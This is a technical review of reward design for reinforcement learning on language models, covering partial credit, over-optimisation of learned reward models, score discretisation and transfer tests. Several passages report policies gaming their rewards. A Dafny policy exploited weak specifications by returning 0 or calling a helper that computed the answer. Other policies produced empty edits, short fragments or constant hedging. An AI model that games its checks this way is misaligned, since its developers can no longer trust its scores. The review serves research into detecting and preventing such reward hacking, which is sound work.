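On harder Countdown puzzles with five numbers, the second student's starting policy solved only 0.41% in one try. The baseline policy's average reward on test problems stayed at 0.1 throughout training, which is the credit for a well-formed wrong expression, so it had learned only to write valid expressions. With edit-distance credit, single-try accuracy reached 0.98%, compared with 0.16% for the baseline. Finer partial credit may have helped the policy get beyond writing valid expressions, but the gain is tiny and based on 50 problems.

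In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used similar credit on a larger task. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. A program scored 0 if it did not compile, changed the specification, or switched off the verifier. Otherwise, it scored 1 if the proof succeeded and 0.1 if the proof failed. The average score on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

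Tan inspected the outputs for five held-out problems and found that the policy was exploiting weak specifications, so the rise didn't establish that the policy had improved at the original programming tasks. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the policy's program called that function.

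The partial credit contributed little to this flaw. Even if every program that failed verification had compiled and earned 0.1, at least 53% of programs must have passed for the average to reach 0.581. Most of the score therefore came from programs that passed, and a right-or-wrong reward would have had the same flaw.

Partial credit may have mattered more once Tan filtered out the weak specifications. A language model rated 2,334 problems, and Tan kept the 1,149 with faithful and nontrivial specifications. On these problems, the held-out score rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The thesis later treats the last figure as a 9.7% verification rate, but it is an average that includes partial credit. A policy whose programs nearly always compiled but never passed verification would also score just under 0.1. The published figures don't show whether some programs passed or nearly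 all of them only compiled, although the training score also fell, to 0.090, which would fit the second explanation.

Tan then trained a 30-billion-parameter policy that had up to four attempts at each problem and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out problems it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Across individual attempts, the share of programs that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that passed verification rose from 1 or 2% to only about 10%.

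The policy rarely repaired a failed proof. Of 90 successes in the held-out logs, 87 came on the first attempt. After a failed first attempt, about half of the training rollouts ended in empty or nearly empty edits. Under the scoring rule, an empty method body that compiles still earns 0.1, so partial credit could have encouraged these edits. The thesis's experiments can't show whether it did, because they introduced the larger policy, the extra attempts and a new reward at the same time, and none removed the credit for compiling.

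### When to use partial credit in practice

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends partial credit when the reward stays at zero even after the policy has been trained on worked examples. If the policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts, the guide recommends making the reward depend on correctness. The advice comes from Verma's own training runs on one or a few processors. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

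The experiments give this sequence some support. The five-number puzzles provide the clearest evidence for starting with finer credit, though that evidence is weak. The VeRPO results favor keeping correctness in the reward, since all three kinds of partial credit had a higher average with the right-or-wrong part than without it. But they also suggest that partial credit can help a policy that already solves many problems, so a reward that stays at zero may not be the only good reason to use partial credit.

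Verma also describes an evaluation in which the ranking of models changed when the number of examples grew from 36 to 500. The same caution applies to the Countdown results, which cover 50 problems. It applies even more to the Dafny results, because five problems can show that a policy exploited weak specifications but not how often it did so.

Methods that make the reward depend on correctness differ in how they treat near misses. A strict rule gives them no credit, much like the switch to right-or-wrong scores that Shang and colleagues suggest. VeRPO instead adds the correctness and partial-credit scores together and keeps partial credit until training ends. None of these experiments compares the two approaches on the same task, so they don't show whether a policy that has learned from near misses does better when the credit for them stops.

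## Selecting and training answers against a learned reward model

Replacing a program's exact grades with a reward model's predictions adds error, because the model scores some wrong answers higher than the grading rule would. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, so it picks these overrated answers more often than random selection would. Reinforcement learning makes them more common in the policy's output. A larger N or a longer training run produces more of them, and over-optimisation begins when they lower the exact grade by more than the extra search raises it.

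### Why more candidates can make selection worse

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right, and the reward model scores them 1. One answer in 500 is wrong but has a feature that the reward model overrates, and it scores 1.2. All other answers score below 1. Best-of-N then selects a right answer whenever the N candidates include a right one and no overrated one, which has probability $0.998^N - 0.798^N$.

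| Number of candidates | 1 | 8 | 32 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the selected answer is right | 20% | 82% | 94% | 36% | 2% |

This reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one 99.75% of the time, and a test set of a few hundred answers might contain no overrated ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with perfect rankings is optimal for best-of-N, but a nearly perfect one can fail badly if N is large enough.

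Partial credit can make these failures more likely. Suppose the reward model wrongly adds 0.5 to any answer with long working. A short correct answer scores 1, which still beats a long answer graded 0, since that scores 0.5. But it loses to a long near miss graded 0.6, which scores 1.1.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics answers that an imperfect checker had accepted. Human experts rechecked a sample and found more wrong answers among those that the policy had needed many attempts to produce. For example, if a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong when the policy is right half the time, but 91% are wrong when it is right once in a thousand attempts. For step-by-step search with a process reward model, *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing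 the Guide* (2026) traces the failure to the largest overestimates among the bad candidates, which can be large even when the average error is small.

More candidates don't always do harm, however. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse a case in which true quality $G$ and score $P$ both follow bell curves, with correlation $\rho$. On a standardised scale, the expected quality of the selected answer is

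$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{selected}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i P_i\big].$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the scorer gains half as much as a perfect one at every N, and its selections keep improving as N grows. It needs about 31 candidates to match a perfect scorer with 4. For the selections to get worse as N grows, there must therefore be a different kind of error, concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

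### A regressor fitted to partial-credit grades

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested selection on small synthetic programs. Each program is a string of up to six operations on a whole number: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate or square. A hidden program of four operations defines the task. A candidate program's true grade is the share of eight input–output cases it matches.

For each of 60 tasks, they labelled 1,000 random programs with their true grades and fitted a linear regression to predict the grade from 43 surface features: how often each operation appears, how often each pair of operations appears in sequence, and the program's length. This scorer shares the partial-credit recipe's regression loss, graded target, single numerical output and generated problems, although it is not a language model and learns from examples of the task it will score.

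Surface features can't capture everything a program does. For example, "add 1, double, add 1, add 1" turns $x$ into $2x+4$, while "add 1, add 1, double, add 1" turns it into $2x+5$. Both programs have the same operations, neighbouring pairs and length, so the regressor must give them the same score. But if the first is the hidden program, it gets a grade of 1 and the second gets 0.

To measure the damage, Reddy M and Karmakar divide the average true grade of the programs that the scorer selects by the average for a perfect scorer:

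$$\text{soundness at } N = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{true grade of the scorer's choice}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{true grade of the best candidate}]}.$$

With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so soundness starts at 1 for any scorer.

| Number of candidates | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the regressor | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Soundness can fall while the selected programs are still improving, because the best candidate improves faster. Here, the selected programs eventually got worse. Their true grade peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, even as the regressor's scores kept rising. A perfect scorer reached 0.831. A random program averages 0.079, so selection ended up only slightly better than chance.

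A larger replication, with ten operations and 120 tasks, did not reproduce the fall. With a similar regressor, the true grade of the selected answers levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096. Answers selected by a stronger scorer, built from decision trees with 359 features, kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. Soundness still dropped to 0.32 for the weaker scorer and 0.59 for the stronger one. Over-optimisation in the strict sense is not inevitable at these values of N, but much of the extra sampling was wasted with both scorers.

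Scoring new problems was much harder. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained scorers on one set of real Python exercises and tested them on another, the surface-feature scorer's soundness fell from 0.325 with four candidates to 0.016 with 256. A reward model also has to score new problems, although a language model has far better features to use.

### Over-optimisation during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so a kind of answer that the reward model overrates can go from rare to typical. The size of each scoring error also matters more than in best-of-N, because the policy update depends on the gaps between scores, while best-of-N uses only their order.

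Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on Python exercises with GRPO for 400 steps. They compared four sources of reward. The first was a regression on surface features of the code, fitted once to 1,600 of the original policy's programs. The second and third were the same regression, refitted every 25 steps to a tenth of the recent rollouts, with real test results as labels in one and a language model's judgements in the other. The fourth was the test results. The table averages the last 25 steps, except in its final column, which gives the best average reached during training.

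| Source of reward | Final reward | Final test score | Best test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, fitted once | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Regression, refitted to model judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Regression, refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The policy trained on the fixed regression earned the highest reward and had the lowest test score. It ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens. Even the policy trained on real test results fell well below its best score, so over-optimisation may not explain all of the decline in the other runs. The comparison also used only one run per reward.

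Better scorers seem to remain useful for longer in training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on Python exercises, with a language model as judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's ratings rose while the real test score peaked early and then declined. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final test score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 of a policy trained on error-free rewards. There was only one training run per judge.

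In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Claude wrote a critique of each story and then scored it from 0 to 100. One reward model, also built on Qwen3-8B, learned to write both the critique and the score. Another had a scalar head on the final hidden state and learned only the score, using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Both learned from 20,000 stories at first and 10,000 new ones at each update.

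In every iteration, the policy began to over-optimise the scalar-only reward model within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Each update to the reward model restored its agreement with the expert's scores on the current policy's stories, but the agreement dropped sharply again within a few hundred steps. The reward model trained on full critiques took longer to be over-optimised, and the policy trained against it eventually did as well as one trained directly on the expert's scores.

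The two reward models differed in what they learned from and in whether they reasoned before scoring. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Raychev and colleagues found that policies trained to write stories usually peaked higher with judges that did not reason first. Ye and Benton found that a reward model learned as well from critiques without scores as from critiques with them, which suggests that the written explanations contain most of what it needs.

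Unlike exact-answer problems, stories have no correct answer, and the expert's repeated scores for the same story varied by four or five points. A program gives 407 the same grade every time. But a grade of 0.6 leaves out the reason for the mistake, just as the expert's score leaves out the critique. A program that introduced the error of ten could also describe it in words with no extra work, and nobody seems to have tested whether that would make a reward model for sums more robust.

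### When equally good answers get different scores

Over-optimisation can happen even when no wrong answer outscores a right one. As shown earlier, GRPO can turn tiny score differences among worthless rollouts into large updates, and it can do the same among right answers. If a reward model gives 1.01 to four correct solutions with long working and 0.99 to four with short working, the update favours long working as strongly as it would favour four right answers scored 1 over four near misses scored 0.6.

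Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this problem oversensitivity. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, below which a difference in score doesn't count, they define two measures:

$$D(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid a \text{ is better than } b\big),$$

$$S(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big).$$

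They call $D$ *discriminative ability* and $S$ *specificity*. Oversensitivity is $1 - S$. In one of their examples, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles. It gives −18.8 to Jack Sock, who didn't win.

Their theorem shows that a reward model can rank perfectly and still be highly oversensitive. Suppose answers fall into classes of equal quality, the average scores of neighbouring classes are a distance $s$ apart, and each score has an error spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. A better answer then always scores higher. But with zero tolerance, two equally good answers almost never tie, so $D$ is 1 and $S$ is 0. Measuring $\varepsilon$ in units of $s$, and considering neighbouring classes, gives

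$$D = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon), \qquad \frac{D+S}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon - \frac{3\varepsilon^2}{4}.$$

The average peaks at 5/6, when $\varepsilon$ is 2/3. If there are only two classes, replacing the scores with 0 or 1 at a cut-off midway between them makes both measures equal 1.

That result assumes that the developer knows where to put the cut-off and that errors never exceed half the gap. Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that the average improves when errors follow a bell curve, but the cut-off then reduces discriminative ability. With a gap of three standard deviations and zero tolerance, their formulas show specificity rising from 0 to 87.5% and discriminative ability falling from 98.3% to 87.1%, mostly because better and worse answers now tie.

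Their practical method estimates which scores are too close to separate:

1. Score each answer four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, a technique called *dropout*, and measure how much the scores vary.
2. Use that variation to estimate the probability that any two answers differ by less than a chosen amount.
3. Group answers so that every pair in a group has a high enough probability of being equivalent.
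4. Replace the scores with whole numbers that give the order of the groups.

This slowed GRPO training by about 15%. It needs no retraining, but developers must choose how large a difference counts as meaningful and the probability required for grouping. Viswanathan and colleagues chose both settings for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts.

They tested four reward models on questions with several equally good answers. Each table cell shows the percentage before and after grouping. The last column shows the share of questions on which every right answer scored above every wrong one.

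| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All right above all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

The loss of discriminative ability is large in the last column, though Viswanathan and colleagues describe it as modest. A single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails a question. Grouping is a poor fit for best-of-N, because it doesn't matter which of several right answers is selected, while a tie for the top score can lead to a wrong one being selected. Grouping makes more sense in reinforcement learning, where differences in score between right answers change the policy.

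In the controlled experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used prompts with precise, checkable instructions to build a set of preference pairs with a known flaw. In 80% or 90% of pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of pairs were flawed, a policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge constantly and got worse at following instructions. With 10%, its performance declined somewhat. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved instruction-following performance. Clipping extreme scores worked with 10% flawed pairs but failed badly with 20%.

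One experiment used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of mathematics, instruction-following and chat prompts, without a checker. Across three tests and two training settings, grouping was clearly better in 10 of 24 comparisons and not clearly different in the other 14. Those 14 include a large drop in average accuracy on the MATH problems, from 51.6% to 33.4% in one setting with Skywork V2, which wasn't significant because the three runs varied so much. With GRM and a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy, grouping raised accuracy from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below the untrained policy's 47.2%.

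### Using fewer score levels

Regression to partial-credit grades has the same weakness, although these reward models didn't learn from such grades. Two near misses that both deserve 0.6 might get 0.58 and 0.62, and the difference becomes part of the training signal. With partial credit, the developer already knows the possible grades, so a program could round each prediction to the nearest one. For the illustrative dataset of sums, those grades are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.

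Rounding works well for small errors near those levels. It fails when the reward model can't distinguish 417 from 407 and predicts about 0.8 for both, as in the earlier example, because 0.8 is halfway between 0.6 and 1. Rounding then turns a trivial difference, such as 0.79 versus 0.81, into a difference between rewards of 0.6 and 1. Grouping by uncertainty would be more likely to put both answers in the same group.

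Grouping has a different drawback for partial credit, because it replaces the chosen grades with evenly spaced ranks. A developer might give near misses only 0.2 so that a policy gains little by settling for them. But if a set of rollouts contains right answers, near misses and worthless answers, their ranks are 2, 1 and 0, so a near miss is still worth half as much as a right answer. Assigning the original grades to the groups would avoid this, if the program can determine which grade each group represents.

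### Collecting fresh labels from the current policy

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers diverge from those in the reward model's training data. New labels can correct the errors that the policy has started to exploit. In the GRPO comparison, refitting the regression to test results from only a tenth of the rollouts raised the final test score from 0.063 to 0.397. Refitting it to model judgements instead raised the score to only 0.288.

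Ye and Benton also updated their scalar-only model with fresh labels, but over-optimisation returned each time. One likely reason is that their procedure leaves hundreds of steps between updates, whereas Reddy M and Karmakar refitted theirs every 25 steps. Updating that often is practical when a program grades the answers but expensive when an expert does.

Fresh labels also make a reward model more robust, though ordinary tests can miss the improvement. Ye and Benton restarted policies from scratch and trained them with full-critique reward models from earlier and later updates. On the first stories, both sets of reward models gave scores that matched the expert's about equally well, but after several hundred steps the later models' scores matched better. Only policies trained with the later reward models fully matched the results of training on the expert's scores.

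The evidence is mixed on which answers to label. In the small program tests, 150 labels on programs the scorer selected improved soundness more than 1,500 labels on random programs did. On the real Python exercises, where one scorer had to cover many problems, labelling its selections worked no better than labelling at random. Labelling some of each is a sensible precaution, although a mixture didn't beat random labels on the Python exercises either.

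*Cooper* (2025) also updates a reward model alongside the policy, using rules that rarely accept a wrong answer, and reports less exploitation of the reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) notes that PRIME, which also retrains its reward model during reinforcement learning, becomes prone to exploitation without a checker. In both cases, the benefit of fresh labels depends on a reliable way to check answers.

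### Using the checker where a reference exists

If an answer key is available during training, it is safest to let the checker decide whether an answer is right. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses the checker to sort rollouts into right and wrong, and uses the reward model only to rank them within each group. A wrong answer of 407 can then never outscore the correct 417, even if the reward model overrates it. On problems with both right and wrong rollouts, the reward model usually ranked the right ones higher, with a median score of 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The mean was only 0.79, so it did much worse on some problems, but the checker kept those errors from putting wrong answers above right ones.

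This arrangement can still leave training oversensitive to small score differences among right answers. If all eight rollouts are right, these differences can dominate the update unless the developer gives them the same reward or stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. Where a program can also compute partial credit exactly, as in the experiments with program-computed grades, predicting it with a learned model only adds error. The reward model is more useful for problems without an answer key, but there the checker can't guard against its errors.

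Developers can still use problems with answer keys to decide when to stop. For best-of-N, they can measure the selected answer's accuracy at several values of N and use the value that gives the highest accuracy. During reinforcement learning, they can test the policy's accuracy every 50 steps or so. The reward model's average error is a poor substitute. In Reddy M and Karmakar's GRPO run, that error had almost no correlation with how far the reward exceeded the true test score. Accuracy on problems with keys is a better guide, but only if over-optimisation begins at about the same point on problems without keys.

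## Tests of what carries over from problems with short exact answers

A learned reward model is most useful on problems without answer keys, where its errors are also hardest to measure. Developers therefore have to use other tests to judge whether to trust its scores there. High accuracy on held-out sums is weak evidence, because a model can reach it by several rules, some of which fail when the problems or the answers change.

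### Several rules that fit the same grades

Regression training measures squared error only on the training examples, so two scoring rules that agree on those examples have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Which rule the reward model learns then depends on the backbone, the starting values and how easily the network can represent each rule. Philosophers of science call this problem *underdetermination*. More data from the same generator doesn't solve it if the rules agree on everything the generator can produce.

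In the illustrative dataset of sums, a model could follow a rule of this kind by working out only the last two digits of each possible result. For 17 × 24 + 9, the right answer ends in 17 and the listed mistakes end in 07, 27, 99, 61 and 55, so two digits are enough to assign every grade. The same is true for about nine in ten of the number sets that the program can draw. But this model would also give full marks to wrong answers such as 317 and 517. New templates with the same programmed mistakes probably wouldn't expose the fault.

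A reward model can also learn to judge how an answer is written. *RRM* (2024), a study of reward models trained on preferences, gives the example of training data in which the longer answer is preferred in 80% of pairs, so a model can rank 80% of them correctly by counting tokens. The paper argues that standard training can't always distinguish a preference for length from a preference for some quality that longer answers tend to have.

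Suppose the training answers to the sums include working, and a program wrote the wrong answers, which read a little stiffly. Three rules then fit the grades well, but their predictions differ on other tests.

| Test | Works out the answer | Compares the last two digits | Judges the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 against 407, both from the training generator | 417 wins | 417 wins | 417 wins |
| 417 against 317, both from a policy | 417 wins | tie | no clear winner |
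| Change 24 to 25, then compare 434 with 417 | 434 wins | 434 wins | no clear winner |
| 417 with stiff working against 407 with fluent working | 417 wins | 417 wins | 407 wins |

All three rules pass the first test, the only one that resembles the training data. The other tests separate the rules because each breaks a pattern that always held in training. No single test is enough. For example, changing a number in the question exposes the model that judges writing but not the one that compares two digits.

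### What exact answers leave ungraded

Some qualities of an answer never affect its grade in this kind of data. A solution that explains to a pupil why the multiplication comes first gets the same score of 1 as one that gives only the correct answer, 417. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out also gets a 1, unless the grading rule checks the steps. The data also contains no questions with many acceptable answers, such as how to design an experiment or what might explain a patient's symptoms. A reward model may still rate answers to such questions sensibly, but that ability would have to come from its backbone rather than from training on these grades.

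Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, estimated how many real examination questions have answers that are easy to check. Of their mathematics problems, 60.3% had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify, compared with 45.4% of questions in a set covering many subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The mathematics problems came from Chinese educational websites, and their reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, while those in GSM8K and MATH average about one word.

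These percentages understate how much a program can check, because many formulas are checkable too. The multi-subject questions were originally multiple-choice, so a program could have graded them by letter before the team removed the options. Even so, a large part of an ordinary examination is unlike anything in the training data of a reward model trained only on sums.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily make these longer answers checkable. Su and colleagues rewarded a policy for word overlap between its answer and the reference, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. The trained policy scored 41.7% on the mathematics questions, below the 43.4% it scored before training. A policy trained with a cruder reward, which was 1 if the reference appeared in the answer and 0 otherwise, scored 57.2%. Word overlap has the same weakness as the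 text-similarity scores that favored broken copies of a reference program.

Rule-based checking can be unreliable even when answers are not prose. The answers to the problems in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. A standard rule-based checker, math-verify, rejected $-4in$ when the reference was $-4ni$. It also rejected a correct infinite product because the reference used a different letter for the index and had a few words in front.

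To compare this rule-based checker with a model-based one, the researchers sampled 200 answers on which it disagreed with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The checker alone accepted half of them, and o3 alone accepted the other half. Two people judged each case. They agreed with each other on 168, and of those, o3 was right on 158 (94.05%) and the checker on the other ten. Because the sample contains only disagreements, these results don't measure o3's general accuracy or how often the checker fails. Both o3 and the checker had the reference answer, which a reward model in use would lack.

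In the same work, policies trained on problems with complex answers also improved on competition problems with numerical answers. This is encouraging, but it shows transfer only for policies and in the less useful direction. The recipe requires a reward model trained on numerical answers to learn to judge more complex ones.

### From easy problems to hard ones

The best evidence for transfer in a scalar-head model is on transfer from easier to harder problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained policies and reward models only on levels 1 to 3 of the five difficulty levels in the MATH competition problems, then tested them on levels 4 and 5 as well. The reward models learned from right-or-wrong labels on whole solutions and on single steps, which people had marked. Like the partial-credit recipe, this design uses a scalar head and problems with exact answers,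 but it does not use graded targets or generated problems.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 1,024 sampled solutions.

| Size of policy and reward model | Test problems | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | levels 1–3 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 55.1 |
| 7 billion | levels 4–5 | 19.2 | 24.1 | 19.9 |
| 34 billion | levels 1–3 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 67.4 |
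| 34 billion | levels 4–5 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 27.0 |

Weighting the vote helped about as much on the hard problems as on the easy ones. For the smaller models, it added 4.9 points on the hard problems and 6.4 on the easy ones, and for the larger models, 6.2 and 5.9. The scores therefore kept most of their value on problems harder than any in training. But picking the highest-rated solution barely beat the majority vote on the hard problems and lost to it on the easy ones. The highest scores were unreliable, as over-optimisation would predict, even though the scores were informative when added up over many solutions.

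Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. They trained a reward model on introductory exercises and used it to choose among 16 programs for each interview-level problem. With 34-billion-parameter models, 10.7% of the chosen programs passed every test, compared with 3.3% when only one program was sampled. On 100 competition-level problems, the number solved rose from none to three.

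The gains on hard problems were much smaller in reinforcement learning. A policy trained on the easy problems with their answer keys solved 15.3% of the hard ones. A second policy also trained on the hard problems, where its only reward came from the reward model, and solved 16.0%, or about two more problems. When a policy instead learned from pairs of better and worse solutions, adding the hard problems to training lowered accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%.

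In all these experiments, the hard problems are from the same subject as the easy ones and have the same kind of answer. The results make it unlikely that the reward models had merely memorised answers, but they can't show what happens when the task changes.

### From formal proofs to ordinary language

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained process reward models on two formal tasks: deduction in symbolic logic, and writing machine-checkable proofs that a proposed answer to a school word problem is right.

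Programs supplied all the labels. Suppose a logic step concludes B from "A" and "A implies B". The program adds "not B" to the premises and uses Z3, an automatic solver, to check whether all three statements can be true together. They can't, so the step is valid. Isabelle, a proof checker, was used to label the steps in the word problems. This produced 40,000 labelled steps, half of them labelled wrong. The method takes its labels from programs, as the partial-credit recipe does, but it labels each step only as right or wrong, and the reward model outputs the word "correct" or "incorrect" instead of using a scalar head.

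Kamoi and colleagues then used the reward models to pick one of seven solutions to each problem in twelve benchmarks written in ordinary language. Each cell below gives average accuracy when the same language model judged the steps before and after the training.

| Test tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
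| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
| Timetables, tracking objects, sorting words | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

The first two rows are informal versions of the training tasks, and both models improved on them by one or two points. The last three rows are less like the training tasks. Llama gained six to eight points on two of them and lost two points on the other, while none of Qwen's changes there was statistically significant. Formal training seems to have given the weaker judge an ability that the stronger one already had. Kamoi and colleagues also tried a newer backbone, Qwen 3 4B, and its average over five benchmarks rose by only 0.7 points.

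The improvement in finding mistakes was much clearer. On ProcessBench, the chance that a right step scored above a wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. Better detection of wrong steps evidently doesn't bring an equal gain in choosing solutions, perhaps because the seven candidates are often all wrong or all correct.

Training on ordinary mathematics transferred less well in the same comparison. Kamoi and colleagues group three existing reward models for mathematics or coding with Qwen 2.5 7B. All three scored below the untrained Qwen model on average in the third and fifth rows, though above it on the knowledge questions. Razin and colleagues had found something similar with scalar heads, which ranked chat and code at close to chance after training on mathematics. The reward models in Kamoi and colleagues' comparison differ in more than their training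 problems, so it doesn't prove that logic is better training material than arithmetic.

The formally trained model also became strict, like its checkers. One solution correctly reduced an inequality to $4.2 < x < 5.44$, rounding 5.444… to two decimal places. The untrained Llama model gave this step 1.00, and the trained one gave it 0.68. A proof checker has to reject rounding, but the rounding makes no difference to a person looking for a whole number between those limits. A reward model trained on sums where 407 is a mistake could develop the same fault and mark down a sensible estimate in a problem that asks for one.

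All twelve benchmarks still have definite answers, and Kamoi and colleagues measured success by whether the chosen solution reached them. Their results therefore support transfer from formal to informal reasoning, but do not show whether a reward model trained this way can recognise a clear explanation or compare two acceptable designs.

### Removing or changing the question

A reward model can work out the answer only if it is given the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this to test reward models trained to predict whether mathematics solutions are correct. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or cut out part of the solution. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems when each reward model chose among 16 or 8 solutions.

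| What the reward model received | Skywork process model, 16 solutions | Llama outcome model, 8 solutions | Llama process model, 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
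| No reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 81% of their improvement over using no reward model. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mostly score a solution on whether it is consistent with itself, which they can do without understanding the problem.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a written solution usually repeats the question. For example, "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 + 9 = 417" contains the whole problem, 17 × 24 + 9. A reward model that checked each calculation would lose very little accuracy if the question were removed. It would miss only solutions that misread the problem and solved the wrong one correctly, such as getting 561 from 17 × (24 + 9).

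The test with mismatched questions is more informative. Every candidate solution is wrong when the question comes from another problem, so a perfect checker would give all of them 0 and choose at random. Its accuracy would fall to about the level of no reward model. The accuracy of both Llama models fell almost exactly to that level. If they had judged only internal consistency, their accuracy would have stayed near 32%. The Skywork model kept about half of its advantage, so it seems to rely less on the question, but that advantage was only two points to begin with.

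Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones and measured how much the Skywork model's scores changed. The scores changed more than when the question was missing, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues present this as sensitivity to numerical consistency, but a good checker's scores should also change in this test. If the question changes from 17 × 24 + 9 to 17 × 25 + 9, the score for 417 should fall. A stronger test would also score 434 and check whether it now scores higher than 417.

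Scores changed most when Xu and colleagues removed all the working and left only the final answer. These reward models had been trained on worked solutions, and apparently couldn't rate a bare number in the same way. A model trained on the illustrative dataset would have the opposite problem, because it would be trained only on bare answers. Its scores would have to depend on the question, but it wouldn't learn to assess an argument. Adding worked solutions would train it to do that, but would again let it score answers without using the question.

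### Answers from a different writer

Whenever developers apply an old reward model to a new policy, the reward model has to score different answers, even if the problems stay the same. This can be as damaging as switching to a new subject.

Another student project from the Stanford course that produced the Countdown experiments measured the loss in machine-learning competitions, where a program builds a predictor and earns a score on hidden data. The student trained a reward model on pairs of existing competition entries to give the better-scoring entry the higher reward. The model ranked 62.8% of 3,714 held-out pairs correctly. On 512 pairs of programs written by the student's own policy, it ranked only 52.1% correctly, which is within sampling error of guessing. After 200 further training steps on 512 other pairs from that policy, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to 69.3%.

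The change of writer may not explain all of the initial fall. The policy had settled on one standard approach, so its programs may have been unusually hard to tell apart, and on the competition entries accuracy was 72.3% for easy pairs but only 55.4% for hard ones. The policy's programs also all addressed a single competition. The recovery shows that the pairs could be ranked and that a small amount of fresh data was enough to learn how. But the refreshed model may have learned what separates good and bad versions of one program, which would be little help with the next competition.

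This task is checkable and its scores on hidden data are graded, so it is closer to the partial-credit recipe than most tasks are. However, the reward model learned only which of the two scores in each pair was higher, not their values.

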